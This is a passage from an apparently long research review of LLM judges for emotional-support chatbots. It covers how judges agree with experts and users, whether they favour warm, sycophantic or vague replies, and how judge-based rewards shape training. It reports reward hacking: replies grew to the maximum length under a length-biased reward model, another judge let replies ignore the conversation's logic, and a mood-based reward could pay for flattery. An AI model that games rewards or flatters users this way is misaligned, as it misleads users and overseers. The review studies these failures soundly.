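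The prompt Kumar and colleagues gave the LLMs also includes three examples with expert scores, advice such as "Validate First, Solve Later", and instructions to mirror the person's words and promise to stay with them. In one of its examples, a 52-year-old has just lost their job, and the supporter says 52 is still young and asks whether they have looked at unemployment. The prompt recommends acknowledging the shock and asking what scares them most instead. That's sensible for the first few minutes, but the prompt has no rule for when someone needs information more than further acknowledgement. If the experts see support the same way, a judge could agree with them completely and still favor replies that over-soothe.

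Another limitation is that people wrote all the replies, and the raters scored them one at a time. Telling a clumsy human reply from a skilful one is easier than choosing between two chatbot replies that both validate, paraphrase and advise. The study tested three LLMs that are now old, so newer judges may do better, but they would still need to be tested on pairs of chatbot replies.

### Lay readers and people seeking support

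Lay raters gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one lay rater thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The comparison is a little unfair to the lay raters, because up to eleven of them rated each conversation, which made one unusual answer more likely.

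Lay readers can still recognise some of what experts look for. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reliably identified replies that follow the experts' norms as expressing more empathy.

One of the four datasets in the Nature Machine Intelligence study also includes ratings from the people who had sought support. On six questions about how the reply made them feel, their ratings agreed modestly with the lay raters' (median kappa 0.33) and hardly at all with the experts' (0.11). The experts may still have preferred the same replies, because kappa falls when one group gives higher scores than another, even if both put the replies in the same order. The people seeking support mostly gave 5s, 6s and 7s out of 7. Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated these scores and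 the lay raters'.

Even so, knowing that a judge agrees with experts is little help in predicting whether it agrees with users. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the experts' ($r_{JE}$), and the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the users' ($r_{EU}$). The judge's correlation with the users must then lie within

$$r_{JE}\,r_{EU} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JE}^2)(1-r_{EU}^2)}$$

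which runs from −0.74 to 0.86. The judge could follow the users' preferences closely or mostly pick the replies they liked least.

### Predicting which reply a user would choose

In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the users. Eleven adults in the United States had 200 conversations with chatbots whose names they didn't know, on assigned topics that included debt, breakups and cooking. After each conversation, the participant noted, turn by turn, what each reply had done and what they would have preferred. The chatbot used these notes to write a second reply. The participant then wrote a third, which could draw on the other two but not copy them, and compared all three in pairs. Later, eleven models ranked the three unlabelled replies to predict the participant's preferences.

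Claude Opus 4.7 got the most comparisons right, at 64.6%, and Qwen 2.5 72B the fewest, at 45.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Lubrano and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how well the whole rankings matched. For three replies without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. A perfect ranking scores 1, one with a single pair reversed 0.33, and a completely reversed one −1.

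Opus 4.7 averaged 0.34, but five of the eleven models averaged below zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.015) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.030) did about as well as guessing. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Grok 4 scored between −0.135 and −0.125, so they slightly favoured replies that the participants liked less.

These scores are hard to interpret because the participant wrote one of the three replies, which appears in two of the three comparisons. If participants always preferred their own reply, a model that always picked the human-sounding reply, and picked at random between the two chatbot replies, would score 83% without taking the participant into account. A model that always picked polished chatbot prose over the participant's reply would score 17%. The scores may therefore partly reflect a general preference for or against human writing. People may also write the reply they would most like to hear, such as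 one saying they were right all along, so a judge that predicted their choices perfectly might favour replies that tell users they are right.

Eleven people are far too few to represent chatbot users, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations. Opus 4.7's accuracy ranged from 54% for one participant to 78% for another, who contributed 37 conversations. Without that second participant, its overall accuracy would fall to about 62%. But an Opus model came first for seven of the eleven participants, so the Opus lead doesn't depend on one person. The study is good evidence that leading models from the spring of 2026 often failed to pick the reply these participants preferred. It can't give a reliable accuracy for users in general, and newer models may do better.

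Knowing what kind of reply a user wants doesn't seem to be enough to choose the right one. The models also predicted what the participant wanted from a reply, such as a follow-up question or validation. Opus 4.7 ranked the replies best but was the least accurate at these predictions (76.7%). Mistral Large was the most accurate (82.7%) but ranked the replies barely better than chance. In a smaller test on 25 conversations, most models did no better overall when they also received the participant's mood ratings and psychological profile. This is discouraging for prompts like Echo-N1's, which require the judge to infer a profile of the user from much less information.

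People also found it hard to predict the participants' choices. Three annotators tried it for seven of the conversations and got 50%, 63% and 72% right. Their agreement was poor on which reply the participant preferred (kappa between −0.02 and 0.23) but moderate on which behaviours the participant wanted (0.38 to 0.51).

One annotator had also been the participant in one of these conversations, and weeks later they matched only 60% of their own earlier choices. If people are typically this inconsistent, even a judge that always knew a person's usual favourite would be right only about 72% of the time. This assumes that the person picks their usual favourite with the same probability $p$ each time. They then repeat a choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.6 when $p$ is about 0.72. One person's answers about one conversation are very weak evidence, but they are a reason not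 to expect a score near 100%.

### What human disagreement does to the test

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) think human ratings are too unstable to validate a judge of supportive conversation. They cite earlier research that puts the correlation between human raters at about 0.45. Instead, they rely largely on whether LLM judges from different companies agree.

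The judges agreed with each other more closely than with the participants. On 74 real support conversations between people, the main judge's scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other judges, but the judges' combined scores had a correlation of only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings. Even 0.40 overstates the agreement, because many participants gave the same high scores, and the figure fell to 0.15 on a measure that accounts for ties.

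Agreement among LLM judges is weak evidence that they're right, because models trained on similar text can share the same preferences. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale for restraint in giving advice. The judges may be right that GPT-5 offers solutions when it should listen, but they could all agree on that even if its users needed the advice. A rubric that rewards restraint might also favour a reply that only soothes.

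The figure of 0.45 also isn't a limit on how well a judge can match people. Suppose each rater's score is a shared opinion plus some random noise, and the correlation between two raters is $r$. A judge that captured the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with a single rater, or 0.67 when $r$ is 0.45. Its correlation with the average of $k$ raters would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

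which comes to 0.94 for ten raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides an example from the grading of second-language speech. Pairs of raters had an average correlation of only 0.39, but the average of all 80 raters was almost free of noise.

A bigger panel helps only if its members share an opinion. If half of them want comfort and half want a plan, the average may not match anyone's opinion. The weak agreement about endorsement between Chi and colleagues' two experts could be noise, or the experts could have understood endorsement differently.

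Low agreement on scores can also hide agreement on rankings, as *PsyEvo* (2026) points out about three people who rated counselling replies. If one rater gives two replies a 2 and a 3, and another gives them a 4 and a 5, both still prefer the second reply. Pairwise judging only requires them to agree on that preference.

Some ratings may not reflect an opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to help train a model. Decades of survey research have found that people answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, where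 people rated how harmful requests were, a person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Hardly anyone could have a strong opinion about a greeting. Neither dataset focuses on emotional support, but Ghafouri and colleagues list it among the subjects on which raters may form their preferences as they rate. If they do, a judge could agree with them by responding to whatever swayed them, such as the tone of a reply or the order of the two replies.

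Inconsistent answers can still carry information. Someone who chooses reply A three times out of four has a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable. But in the harm ratings, the errors didn't simply average out across annotators. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The remaining annotators weren't necessarily right, but the result depended heavily on which annotators were included.

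Developers can find unstable ratings by showing people some pairs twice, with the order reversed or the question reworded. But these checks won't reveal that raters interpret the question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. They also warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment rather than what helps them over time. A rater who always takes "empathic" to mean "comforting" would pass every consistency check, and so would a judge that learned to agree with that rater.

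## Do LLM judges prefer warm but shallow replies?

The simplest way to catch a judge that takes "empathic" to mean "comforting" is to offer it one reply that is warm but shallow and another that is plain but useful. For the user whose manager presented their report, the pair could be:

> I'm so sorry. That sounds incredibly painful, and anyone would feel hurt. Please be gentle with yourself tonight.

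> You don't know yet how she introduced the report, so it's worth asking her how she described your part in it before you decide what to do.

A judge may pick the first reply because of its kind words, or because the second reply gives unrequested advice or leaves open the possibility that the manager behaved fairly. To find the cause, a study has to vary warmth, agreement with the user, and substance one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary replies that differ in all three, or from replies that differ in only one but have nothing to do with distress.

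### Where people and LLM judges disagree

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and researchers at three universities, comes closest to the setting in question. It uses 300 unfinished conversations between someone seeking support and someone giving it. Of these, 280 come from a collection in which one crowdworker played a person in difficulty and another played a supporter with some training. Each conversation stops after the seeker says something like "I feel like giving up", where several kinds of reply could work. In the other 20, an LLM rewrote the seeker's messages to make them hostile.

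For each conversation, three people and 16 language models wrote the next reply, in one to three sentences. LLM judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families then compared the replies in pairs. They scored five dimensions and had to pick a winner:

- **Human alignment:** the reply sounds like something a thoughtful person might say.
- **Empathic responsiveness:** it acknowledges and validates the seeker's feelings and conveys understanding.
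- **Attunement:** it follows the details of the conversation and doesn't offer generic reassurance.
- **Resonance:** it moves the conversation forward, for example with a relevant question or a concrete next step.
- **Task-following:** it stays within the supporter's role and addresses the seeker's goals.

Human annotators also judged the pairs. According to the main text, they did not see the rubric and chose the message that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. A figure caption, however, describes them as using the rubric. If the main text is right, people and LLM judges were answering slightly different questions, and the rubric could explain some of their disagreements.

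Across 1,125 comparisons, the LLM judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. In emotionally ambiguous cases, agreement between people and LLM judges fell to 61.3%.

That fall follows largely from how the researchers defined ambiguity, rather than from a weakness in the judges. A case counted as ambiguous if the five human annotators had no clear consensus and the LLM judges' scores were mixed. If the annotators split three to two, for example, no judge could reliably match the majority, because only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of annotators agree and the result would reverse if one person in the majority had chosen differently.

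*HEART* reports its finding about warmth in a single sentence. When the verdicts differed, the LLM judges were "more likely to favor stylistically warm responses" that weren't specific to the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." The paper gives no count, significance test or rule for deciding which replies were warm. It's also unclear whether the finding covers all disagreements or only those in ambiguous cases.

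A preference for warm but shallow replies could be real and still change few verdicts. The judges disagreed with people in 21.3% of comparisons, or about 240 of 1,125. People disagreed with each other almost as often, so a judge with no special preference for warmth would have produced nearly as many disagreements. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the 240 pairs set a warm, generic reply against a specific one, and that the judges chose the warm reply in 65 of them while people chose it in the other 35. The judges would then have chosen the warm reply 30 more times than people did, a difference of less than 3% of all comparisons.

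People, like LLM judges, may prefer comforting replies. When human annotators compared a model's reply with a person's, they chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and rated the rest as ties. The models used more reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement than the human writers did, which may partly explain the preference.

### Warmth against attunement

This rubric's attunement dimension explicitly warns against generic reassurance, so a judge that picks a generic reply is going against it. But the rubric also encourages such replies. Its example of a high-scoring reply for human alignment tells the seeker that they seem stuck and disconnected and adds, "That heaviness can be so overwhelming," which a supporter could say to almost anyone who was unhappy.

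*HEART* suggests that LLM judges weigh the five dimensions more evenly than people do, and that people put more weight on attunement and on moving the conversation forward. If so, a warm reply's wins on human alignment and empathic responsiveness can offset a specific reply's wins on attunement and resonance. The judge might then recognise which reply is more specific but give that too little weight.

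The benchmark's results suggest that warmth doesn't usually outweigh a large difference in attunement. This table gives scores on two dimensions for some of the models, along with their overall win rates with the LLM judges.

| Model | Empathic responsiveness | Attunement | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9 | 91.3 | 85.9% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 78.7 | 77.2 | 80.1% |
| GPT-o3 | 69.2 | 83.1 | 79.1% |
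| GPT-4o | 41.1 | 50.7 | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9 | 34.4 | 39.5% |

GPT-5 scored about 10 points lower than Polaris, Hippocratic AI's own model, on empathic responsiveness but 14 points higher on attunement, and it won more often overall. GPT-4o likewise beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with lower empathic responsiveness but higher attunement. A smaller lead on attunement wasn't always enough to win. GPT-o3 led Polaris by 6 points but finished just behind it overall. These scores are averages over many comparisons, and empathic responsiveness covers understanding as well as warmth, so they can't show how a judge decided any one pair. But they make it unlikely that these judges simply pick the more comforting reply.

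*HEART* claims more than this evidence supports when it says that LLMs reward "linguistic proxies for empathy" more readily than genuine emotional insight. The researchers didn't vary warmth, agreement or substance. They also instructed every model to act as a supportive listener and acknowledge the seeker's feelings, so plain but useful replies were probably rare. The three LLM judges agreed with one another more often (85.9%) than with people, but all three received the same rubric.

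### Flattery and vagueness

For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created pairs of replies by having a language model rewrite a reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. The judge compared the two rewrites. Both had been through the model at least once, so the judge couldn't pick one merely because it sounded more like rewritten text.

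To test for sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while the majority of three human annotators preferred it in about 50%. With 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by about 10 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

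This is good evidence that LLM judges in 2025 favored sycophantic replies more than people did. It's weaker evidence that they favored comforting ones, because none of the questions came from someone who was upset. The researchers varied how much the replies agreed with the user, but the more agreeable replies were also more flattering. In their sample reply about the benefits of exercise, the sycophantic version tells the user they are "absolutely right to ask" and praises their insightful question. A judge could prefer that version for the agreement, the compliment or the enthusiasm. In replies to distressed people, endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing, so a judge that rewards agreement won't necessarily reward sympathy.

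The human figure of 50% doesn't show that people saw through the flattery either. They may not have cared about it, and lay readers often miss endorsement even when they are looking for it.

The same study also varied vagueness, which is closer to what makes a reply shallow. For example, a specific answer might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version would say that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. Of the 100 questions in this test, 78 came from people asking about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the LLM judges chose the vague version more often than people did, and that the judges differed most from human preferences on vagueness and length.

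The researchers didn't test replies that were both flattering and vague, so the two results don't show that such a reply would do especially well. Their vague replies also make many broad claims, and a judge may mistake breadth for completeness. "I'm so sorry, that sounds really tough" makes hardly any claims, so the result for vague replies may not apply to it. The closest emotional equivalent of those vague replies would be one that lists everything the user might be feeling, such as hurt, anger, self-doubt and exhaustion, without working out which of these is troubling them most.

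Different kinds of judge also had different weaknesses. Four reward models, trained on preference data to score replies, chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did. On vagueness, however, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. A developer who replaces one kind of judge with the other could therefore remove only one of these biases.

### Emotional tone in maths and science answers

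If LLM judges liked emotional language for its own sake, adding it to any answer should make them favour that answer more. Lukassen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 150 questions in maths and science. Each question had two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer than the other. A language model rewrote each answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful) without changing its conclusion.

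The five judges from 2026 penalized emotional tone. When neither answer had an emotional tone, they picked the clearer one 97% of the time (the median across judges). That fell to 30% when the clearer answer had the emotional tone and rose to 99% when the worse answer had it.

An angry tone on the clearer answer changed the most verdicts, with only 20% staying the same, compared with 24% for a fearful tone and 25% for a sad one. Even a cheerful tone left only 56% unchanged. A cheerful tone rarely helped the worse answer, changing only about 2% of verdicts.

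A rewritten answer in this test might end by exclaiming "for crying out loud" at someone who asked about the price of two cars, and any sensible judge would object to that. The clearer answer was also better mainly because of its clarity, which an emotional rewrite can easily spoil. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of tone would require rewrites that are as clear as the originals.

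This test differs from emotional support in bigger ways. The sad and fearful answers express the speaker's own feelings rather than comfort the user, so only the cheerful ones come close to warmth. The judges' prompt listed criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but not empathy. "I'm sorry you're going through this" is irrelevant in an algebra lesson but not after a bereavement, and the researchers warn that tone may matter more when there is no correct answer. The test rules out a general preference for emotional language, but the same judges may still prefer too much of it where some is appropriate.

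Another result from the same experiments suggests that newer judges might be less likely to favour a wordy, comforting reply. When the researchers padded the clearer answer with redundant phrases, the 2026 judges chose it less often, and their accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it more often, and its accuracy rose from 86% to 95%. The newer judges might also penalise a reply that expresses the same sympathy in three different ways. The judges that preferred flattery and vagueness were models from 2024 and 2025, so those results may not hold for their successors.

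### What different judges give weight to

A judge may choose a warm reply over a more specific one because it doesn't detect the difference in specificity, or because it detects the difference but gives more weight to warmth. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities, which they call perception and prioritisation. They asked 21 LLM judges to pick the better reply in 50,013 pairs. In separate prompts, the judges compared the same replies on 87 attributes, including empathy, warmth, sycophancy, specificity and correctness.

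The researchers then worked out how much each attribute counted towards a judge's choices. Their model gives the probability that the judge picks reply A as

$$P(\text{judge picks } A) = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right)$$

For each attribute $k$, $d_k$ is 1 if the judge finds more of it in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The weight $w_k$ measures how much that attribute counts, $b$ is any general leaning towards A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the total into a probability. A judge with a large positive weight on warmth would tend to pick the warmer of two replies that are otherwise equal.

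Even when two judges picked different winners, they mostly agreed on how the replies differed. They agreed about 90% of the time on which reply was warmer and on which was more empathic, 92% on which was more specific and 86% on which was more insightful. These figures include only cases in which each judge's answer stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped. For empathy, only about 5% of the comparisons met this condition, perhaps because most of the pairs had nothing to do with feelings.

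The weights varied much more across the 19 judges for which they were fitted, a group that excludes two small models that usually chose whichever reply came second. All 19 gave positive weight to correctness, but Gemma-3-27B gave even more weight to empathy, and Gemma-4-31B put following instructions above correctness. Whether an LLM judge prefers warmth therefore depends on which judge a developer uses.

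If this carries over to emotional support, a judge that picks the mirroring reply may well recognize that the understanding reply is more specific but give that less weight. The judges' comparison of two home-workout plans shows how this can happen. All 19 judges found one plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the other more insightful, but the 19 split 11 to 8 on which was better.

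Human raters showed a similar pattern in a small follow-up. On 21 pairs that had divided the LLM judges, seven people agreed on 92.8% of their attribute comparisons but on only 57.6% of their overall choices. Cao, Liu and colleagues picked these pairs to make the differences easy to see, so the figures don't show how often people or judges disagree in general.

The study observed existing replies without changing their warmth or substance, and its weights describe patterns in the judges' choices, not what happens inside the models. Comparing warmth with correctness is also unsuitable for most emotional support, because "I'm here for you" can't be incorrect in the way that a sum can. For over-soothing, the important comparison is between the weights on warmth and on specificity or insight, measured on messages from people who are upset.

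### Preference data and constructive guidance

Oprea and Bâra (2026) conclude in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the models they studied favour replies that give "constructive guidance" over replies that passively validate harmful behaviour. This is only indirect evidence that LLM judges prefer substance, because the models were trained to predict people's choices in a dataset of about 169,000 pairs of replies, whereas LLM judges follow a prompt.

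The conclusion is based on one pair of replies. A user says they feel much better when they drink a lot of alcohol. The preferred reply says the user may be drinking to calm down when stressed, and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness. The rejected reply begins, "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake", then asks how the user feels when they don't drink.

The preferred reply is better, but the two replies differ in more than the guidance they give. The rejected reply fails because it approves of heavy drinking, and it contains little comfort. The preferred reply also guesses why the user drinks, which is a sign of cognitive empathy. Either the approval or the guess could have decided the choice without the advice about breathing.

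Oprea and Bâra support their reading with a method that estimates how much each word adds to a reply's score. "Mindfulness" and "breaths" raised the score of the preferred reply, but "alcohol" raised it by more than twice as much as either. "Alcohol" also raised the score of the rejected reply. A list of influential words can't show that a model prefers guidance to validation.

In the dataset, people's choices had almost no correlation with how positive a reply's sentiment was (0.017) or how many polite expressions it contained (−0.007). They chose replies with joyful or loving language slightly more often. A model trained on these choices would therefore be unlikely to learn to prefer pleasant language.

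That average could still hide a preference among people seeking support. The dataset covers many subjects, including requests for pranks, and cheerful language may help in some conversations and hurt in others. Positive sentiment is also a poor measure of comfort. "That sounds devastating" is comforting, but a program that looks for positive words would probably score it as negative.

### A small bonus for warmth

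The table lists what differed between the replies in each study and which ones the judges preferred.

| Study | What differed between the replies | Subject | What the judges preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HEART* | Potentially everything; ordinary replies | Emotional support | In disagreements with people, more often the warm, unspecific reply (no count) |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, sycophancy | Agreement, together with flattery | Opinion questions | The sycophantic version, in about 75–85% of pairs |
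| Bharadwaj and colleagues, vagueness | Substance | Mostly language-technology research | The vague version, more often than people did |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Emotional tone | Maths and science | The answer without the emotional tone |
| Cao, Liu and colleagues | Potentially everything; ordinary replies | Mixed | It varied by judge, but correctness always counted in a reply's favour |
| Oprea and Bâra | Potentially everything; ordinary replies | Mixed | Almost no link with positive or polite language in the human choices |

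None of these studies compares a warm, shallow reply with a plain, substantive one while holding everything else constant. The narrowest claim that fits all of them is that some LLM judges tend to prefer warm, unspecific replies to distressed people when the two replies are otherwise hard to rank. Even that claim relies heavily on one sentence in *HEART* that gives no count. The evidence that judges reward agreement is much stronger, at least for models from 2024 and 2025.

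However, a preference for warm language that appears mainly in close cases may affect all of them. Suppose the bonus for warm language described earlier is worth 100 rating points. If two replies are otherwise equally good, the warm one wins 64% of the time instead of 50%. If the plain reply is otherwise 600 points better, it wins 95% of the time instead of 97%. The bonus is the same in both cases but would be easy to miss in the second.

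A judge could instead compare substance first and use warmth only to break ties. Its choices would look much the same in ordinary comparisons, so telling the two kinds of judge apart would require pairs in which the difference in substance is known in advance.

Other irrelevant cues mostly change verdicts that the judge was unsure about. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that give a probability for each answer without writing any reasoning. In most of their tests, adding a cue such as a claim about what most people prefer changed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Emotional tone was one of two exceptions that also reversed confident verdicts, possibly because the rewriting had made a clear answer less clear.

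Close cases are common when developers compare leading chatbots, since most can write a fluent, sympathetic reply. In *HEART*, only 71 rating points separate the first-place model from the sixth. A 100-point bonus for warm language would create a bigger gap than that between two equally good models if only one of them used it.

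## What happens when a judge's verdicts train a model?

A 100-point bonus for warm language could matter much more in training than in a ranking. In training, a judge compares thousands of replies of similar quality, and every verdict changes the model that writes the next replies.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a message, and a judge or some other scoring system gives each reply a reward. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write replies like those with higher rewards. If warm replies win slightly more often than plain ones, the next batch contains slightly more warm replies, and the process repeats.

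A standard calculation shows how far this could go. Many training methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If training continued until no further gain was possible, the ratio of warm to plain replies would be

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{warm})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{warm})}{\pi_0(\text{plain})}\; e^{(r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{plain}})/\lambda}$$

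where $\pi_0$ and $\pi^*$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model write each kind of reply, $r$ is the average reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes as many warm replies as plain ones, all equally good, and a reply earns 1 when the judge prefers it to a fixed reference of the same quality. With the 100-point bonus, warm replies win 64% of the time and plain ones 50%, so their rewards differ by 0.14. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the trained model would write about four warm replies for every plain one. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, it would write more than a million. Real training usually stops long before that point, but a slight preference in the judge can clearly become a strong habit in the model.

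### How Echo-N1 earns its reward

Zhang and colleagues trained Echo-N1 against a fixed reference of this kind. For each conversation that called for empathy, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and graded replies, and the team kept one with a grade of 3 out of 5 as the reference. During training, the judge compared each new reply by the chatbot with that reference:

$$r_{\text{empathy}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(y) > p(y_{\text{ref}}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

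Here $y$ is the chatbot's reply, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and $p$ is the judge's probability that a reply is an ideal empathetic response to that user at that moment. A reply that barely beats the reference gets the same reward as one that is far better.

Once a reply is good enough to win, another kind sentence adds nothing to its reward, which limits the incentive to keep adding comfort. But a reply that would narrowly lose could win by adding a kind sentence as easily as by adding an insight.

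A second term, for the quality of reasoning, multiplies the first:

$$R_{\text{empathy}} = R_{\text{process}} \times r_{\text{empathy}}$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many of the key reasoning steps an answer covers and whether it follows the instructions. A correct verdict with an $R_{\text{process}}$ of 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.8, while a wrong verdict receives no reward, however well argued.

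Zhang and colleagues introduce this term for training the judge, whose output contains both reasoning and a verdict. They then include $R_{\text{empathy}}$ in the chatbot's total reward, where they add a reward for sounding human:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{empathy}} + R_{\text{humanlike}}$$

Elsewhere the paper describes the chatbot's empathy reward as just +1 for beating the reference, so it's unclear whether the reasoning term affected the chatbot directly.

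The term seemed to help. When the team fixed it at 1, so that only the verdict counted, the reward quickly levelled off and accuracy on held-out examples then fell. With the term in place, accuracy kept improving. But the term doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The trained judge still counted the word "torture" as evidence of understanding in its verdict on the student with the exam.

### Accurate judges that made bad rewards

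Zhang and colleagues tested their judges on two sets of paired replies. The in-distribution set came from the same annotators as the training data. A different model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies in the out-of-distribution set.

| Judge | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM (scalar) | 98.00% | 78.29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.83% | 91.97% |
| Echo-N1's judge, 32B | 93.30% | 69.00% |
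| Echo-N1's judge, 8B | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, without the extra training | 77.65% | 56.57% |

The labels 32B and 8B give a model's size in billions of parameters. WorldPM is a scalar reward model, which gives each reply a number without writing any reasoning. The other judges are generative, which means they reason in words before choosing, and they got credit for a pair only if they chose correctly in both orders. Random guessing would earn credit on 25% of pairs under that rule, compared with 50% for a single comparison. A judge that is right in both orders on 69% of pairs is right in 69% to 84.5% of single comparisons, because it may get one order right on the remaining pairs. WorldPM's 78.29% therefore doesn't show that it was better on unfamiliar replies than the 32B judge.

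The 32B judge's drop from 93.30% to 69.00% is still worrying. Training changes how the chatbot writes, so the judge soon has to assess replies unlike any it learned from. Gemini held up better, but it needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, and its performance collapsed when the team shortened the prompt. The long prompt made Gemini too slow and expensive to use at every training step.

WorldPM scored best on familiar replies but was the worst as a reward for training. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train the chatbot, replies grew until they hit the maximum length. In WorldPM's own training data, the preferred replies had usually been longer than the rejected ones, and it had learned to reward length itself. If the test pairs followed the same pattern, which seems likely, a judge could have scored well on them largely by picking the longer reply.

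Comparing each reply with a reference delayed the runaway growth in reply length from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing WorldPM's continuous score with an all-or-nothing reward also delayed it, but neither change removed the preference for length. Training with the team's own judge stayed stable, although that run also used the reward for sounding human, which may have discouraged very long replies.

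Something similar happened with the two judges of human-likeness. One was given only the reply, and the other was given the whole conversation. They scored almost the same on the ordinary test (90.83% and 89.45%), but on a set of deliberately hard examples the reply-only judge got 90.6% and the whole-conversation judge only 31.3%. Yet when the reply-only judge was used in training, the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation, so the team could use only the other judge.

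A judge could learn to reward warmth as WorldPM learned to reward length. If the better reply in most training pairs is also the warmer one, a judge that chooses the warmer reply will score well on similar test pairs. Runaway growth in length shows up on a graph within hours, but replies can become steadily more soothing without hitting any limit, and each may look considerate on its own.

### What Echo-N1 learned

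That doesn't seem to have happened to Echo-N1. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 30 long conversations with simulated users, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its replies for cognitive restructuring (roughly what this report calls reframing), affective resonance and encouragement to act. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. It made progress in reframing and some in encouraging action, but its score for affective resonance stayed negative in most conversations. The team describes it as leaning towards rational analysis and action.

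This outcome is surprising because two of the three principles in the judge's prompt reward emotional resonance. The reference replies may already have offered plenty of comfort, so that the chatbot had to beat them on something else. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that a model will learn the qualities its judge's rubric emphasises.

The results also don't establish that Echo-N1 understands its users better, since a chatbot can reframe a situation it has misread. Gemini both wrote the reference replies and scored the conversations, so some of the improvement could come from producing the kind of reply Gemini scores highly.

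### Rewarding the user's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the comparison of replies with a simulated user. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays someone with a problem, and it receives a personality, a backstory and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply, it writes down what the character thinks, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and answers in character. The reward depends on the score after the last turn, $T$:

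$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A conversation that leaves the simulated user at 80 earns 0.8, whether the chatbot got there by helping or by flattering.

Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator works out each change step by step from the character's personality, goals and conversation. That makes the score easier to inspect but doesn't confirm that a real person would feel the same. However, they cite earlier evidence that such scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships.

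The reward could favour soothing because it is scored at the last turn of the conversation, when temporary relief can't be distinguished from recovery. An unwelcome fact might lower the score but spare the user greater distress later. The training prompt adds to the problem by giving the chatbot the goal of improving its friend's mood or bringing the two of them closer.

The hidden goals offer some protection, because a user who wants advice should feel better after getting good advice. In half of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants help with self-reflection, a critical analysis of the problem, an explanation of other people's behaviour, or practical advice. In the other half, the user wants to be heard, deeply understood, praised, or told that they are not at fault. This last goal, which accounts for 66 scenarios, directly rewards the chatbot for agreeing that the user did nothing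 wrong, whether or not that is true.

Wang and colleagues note that their standard simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't serve the simulated user's goal. A simulated user who wants an analysis might therefore be satisfied with a few kind words.

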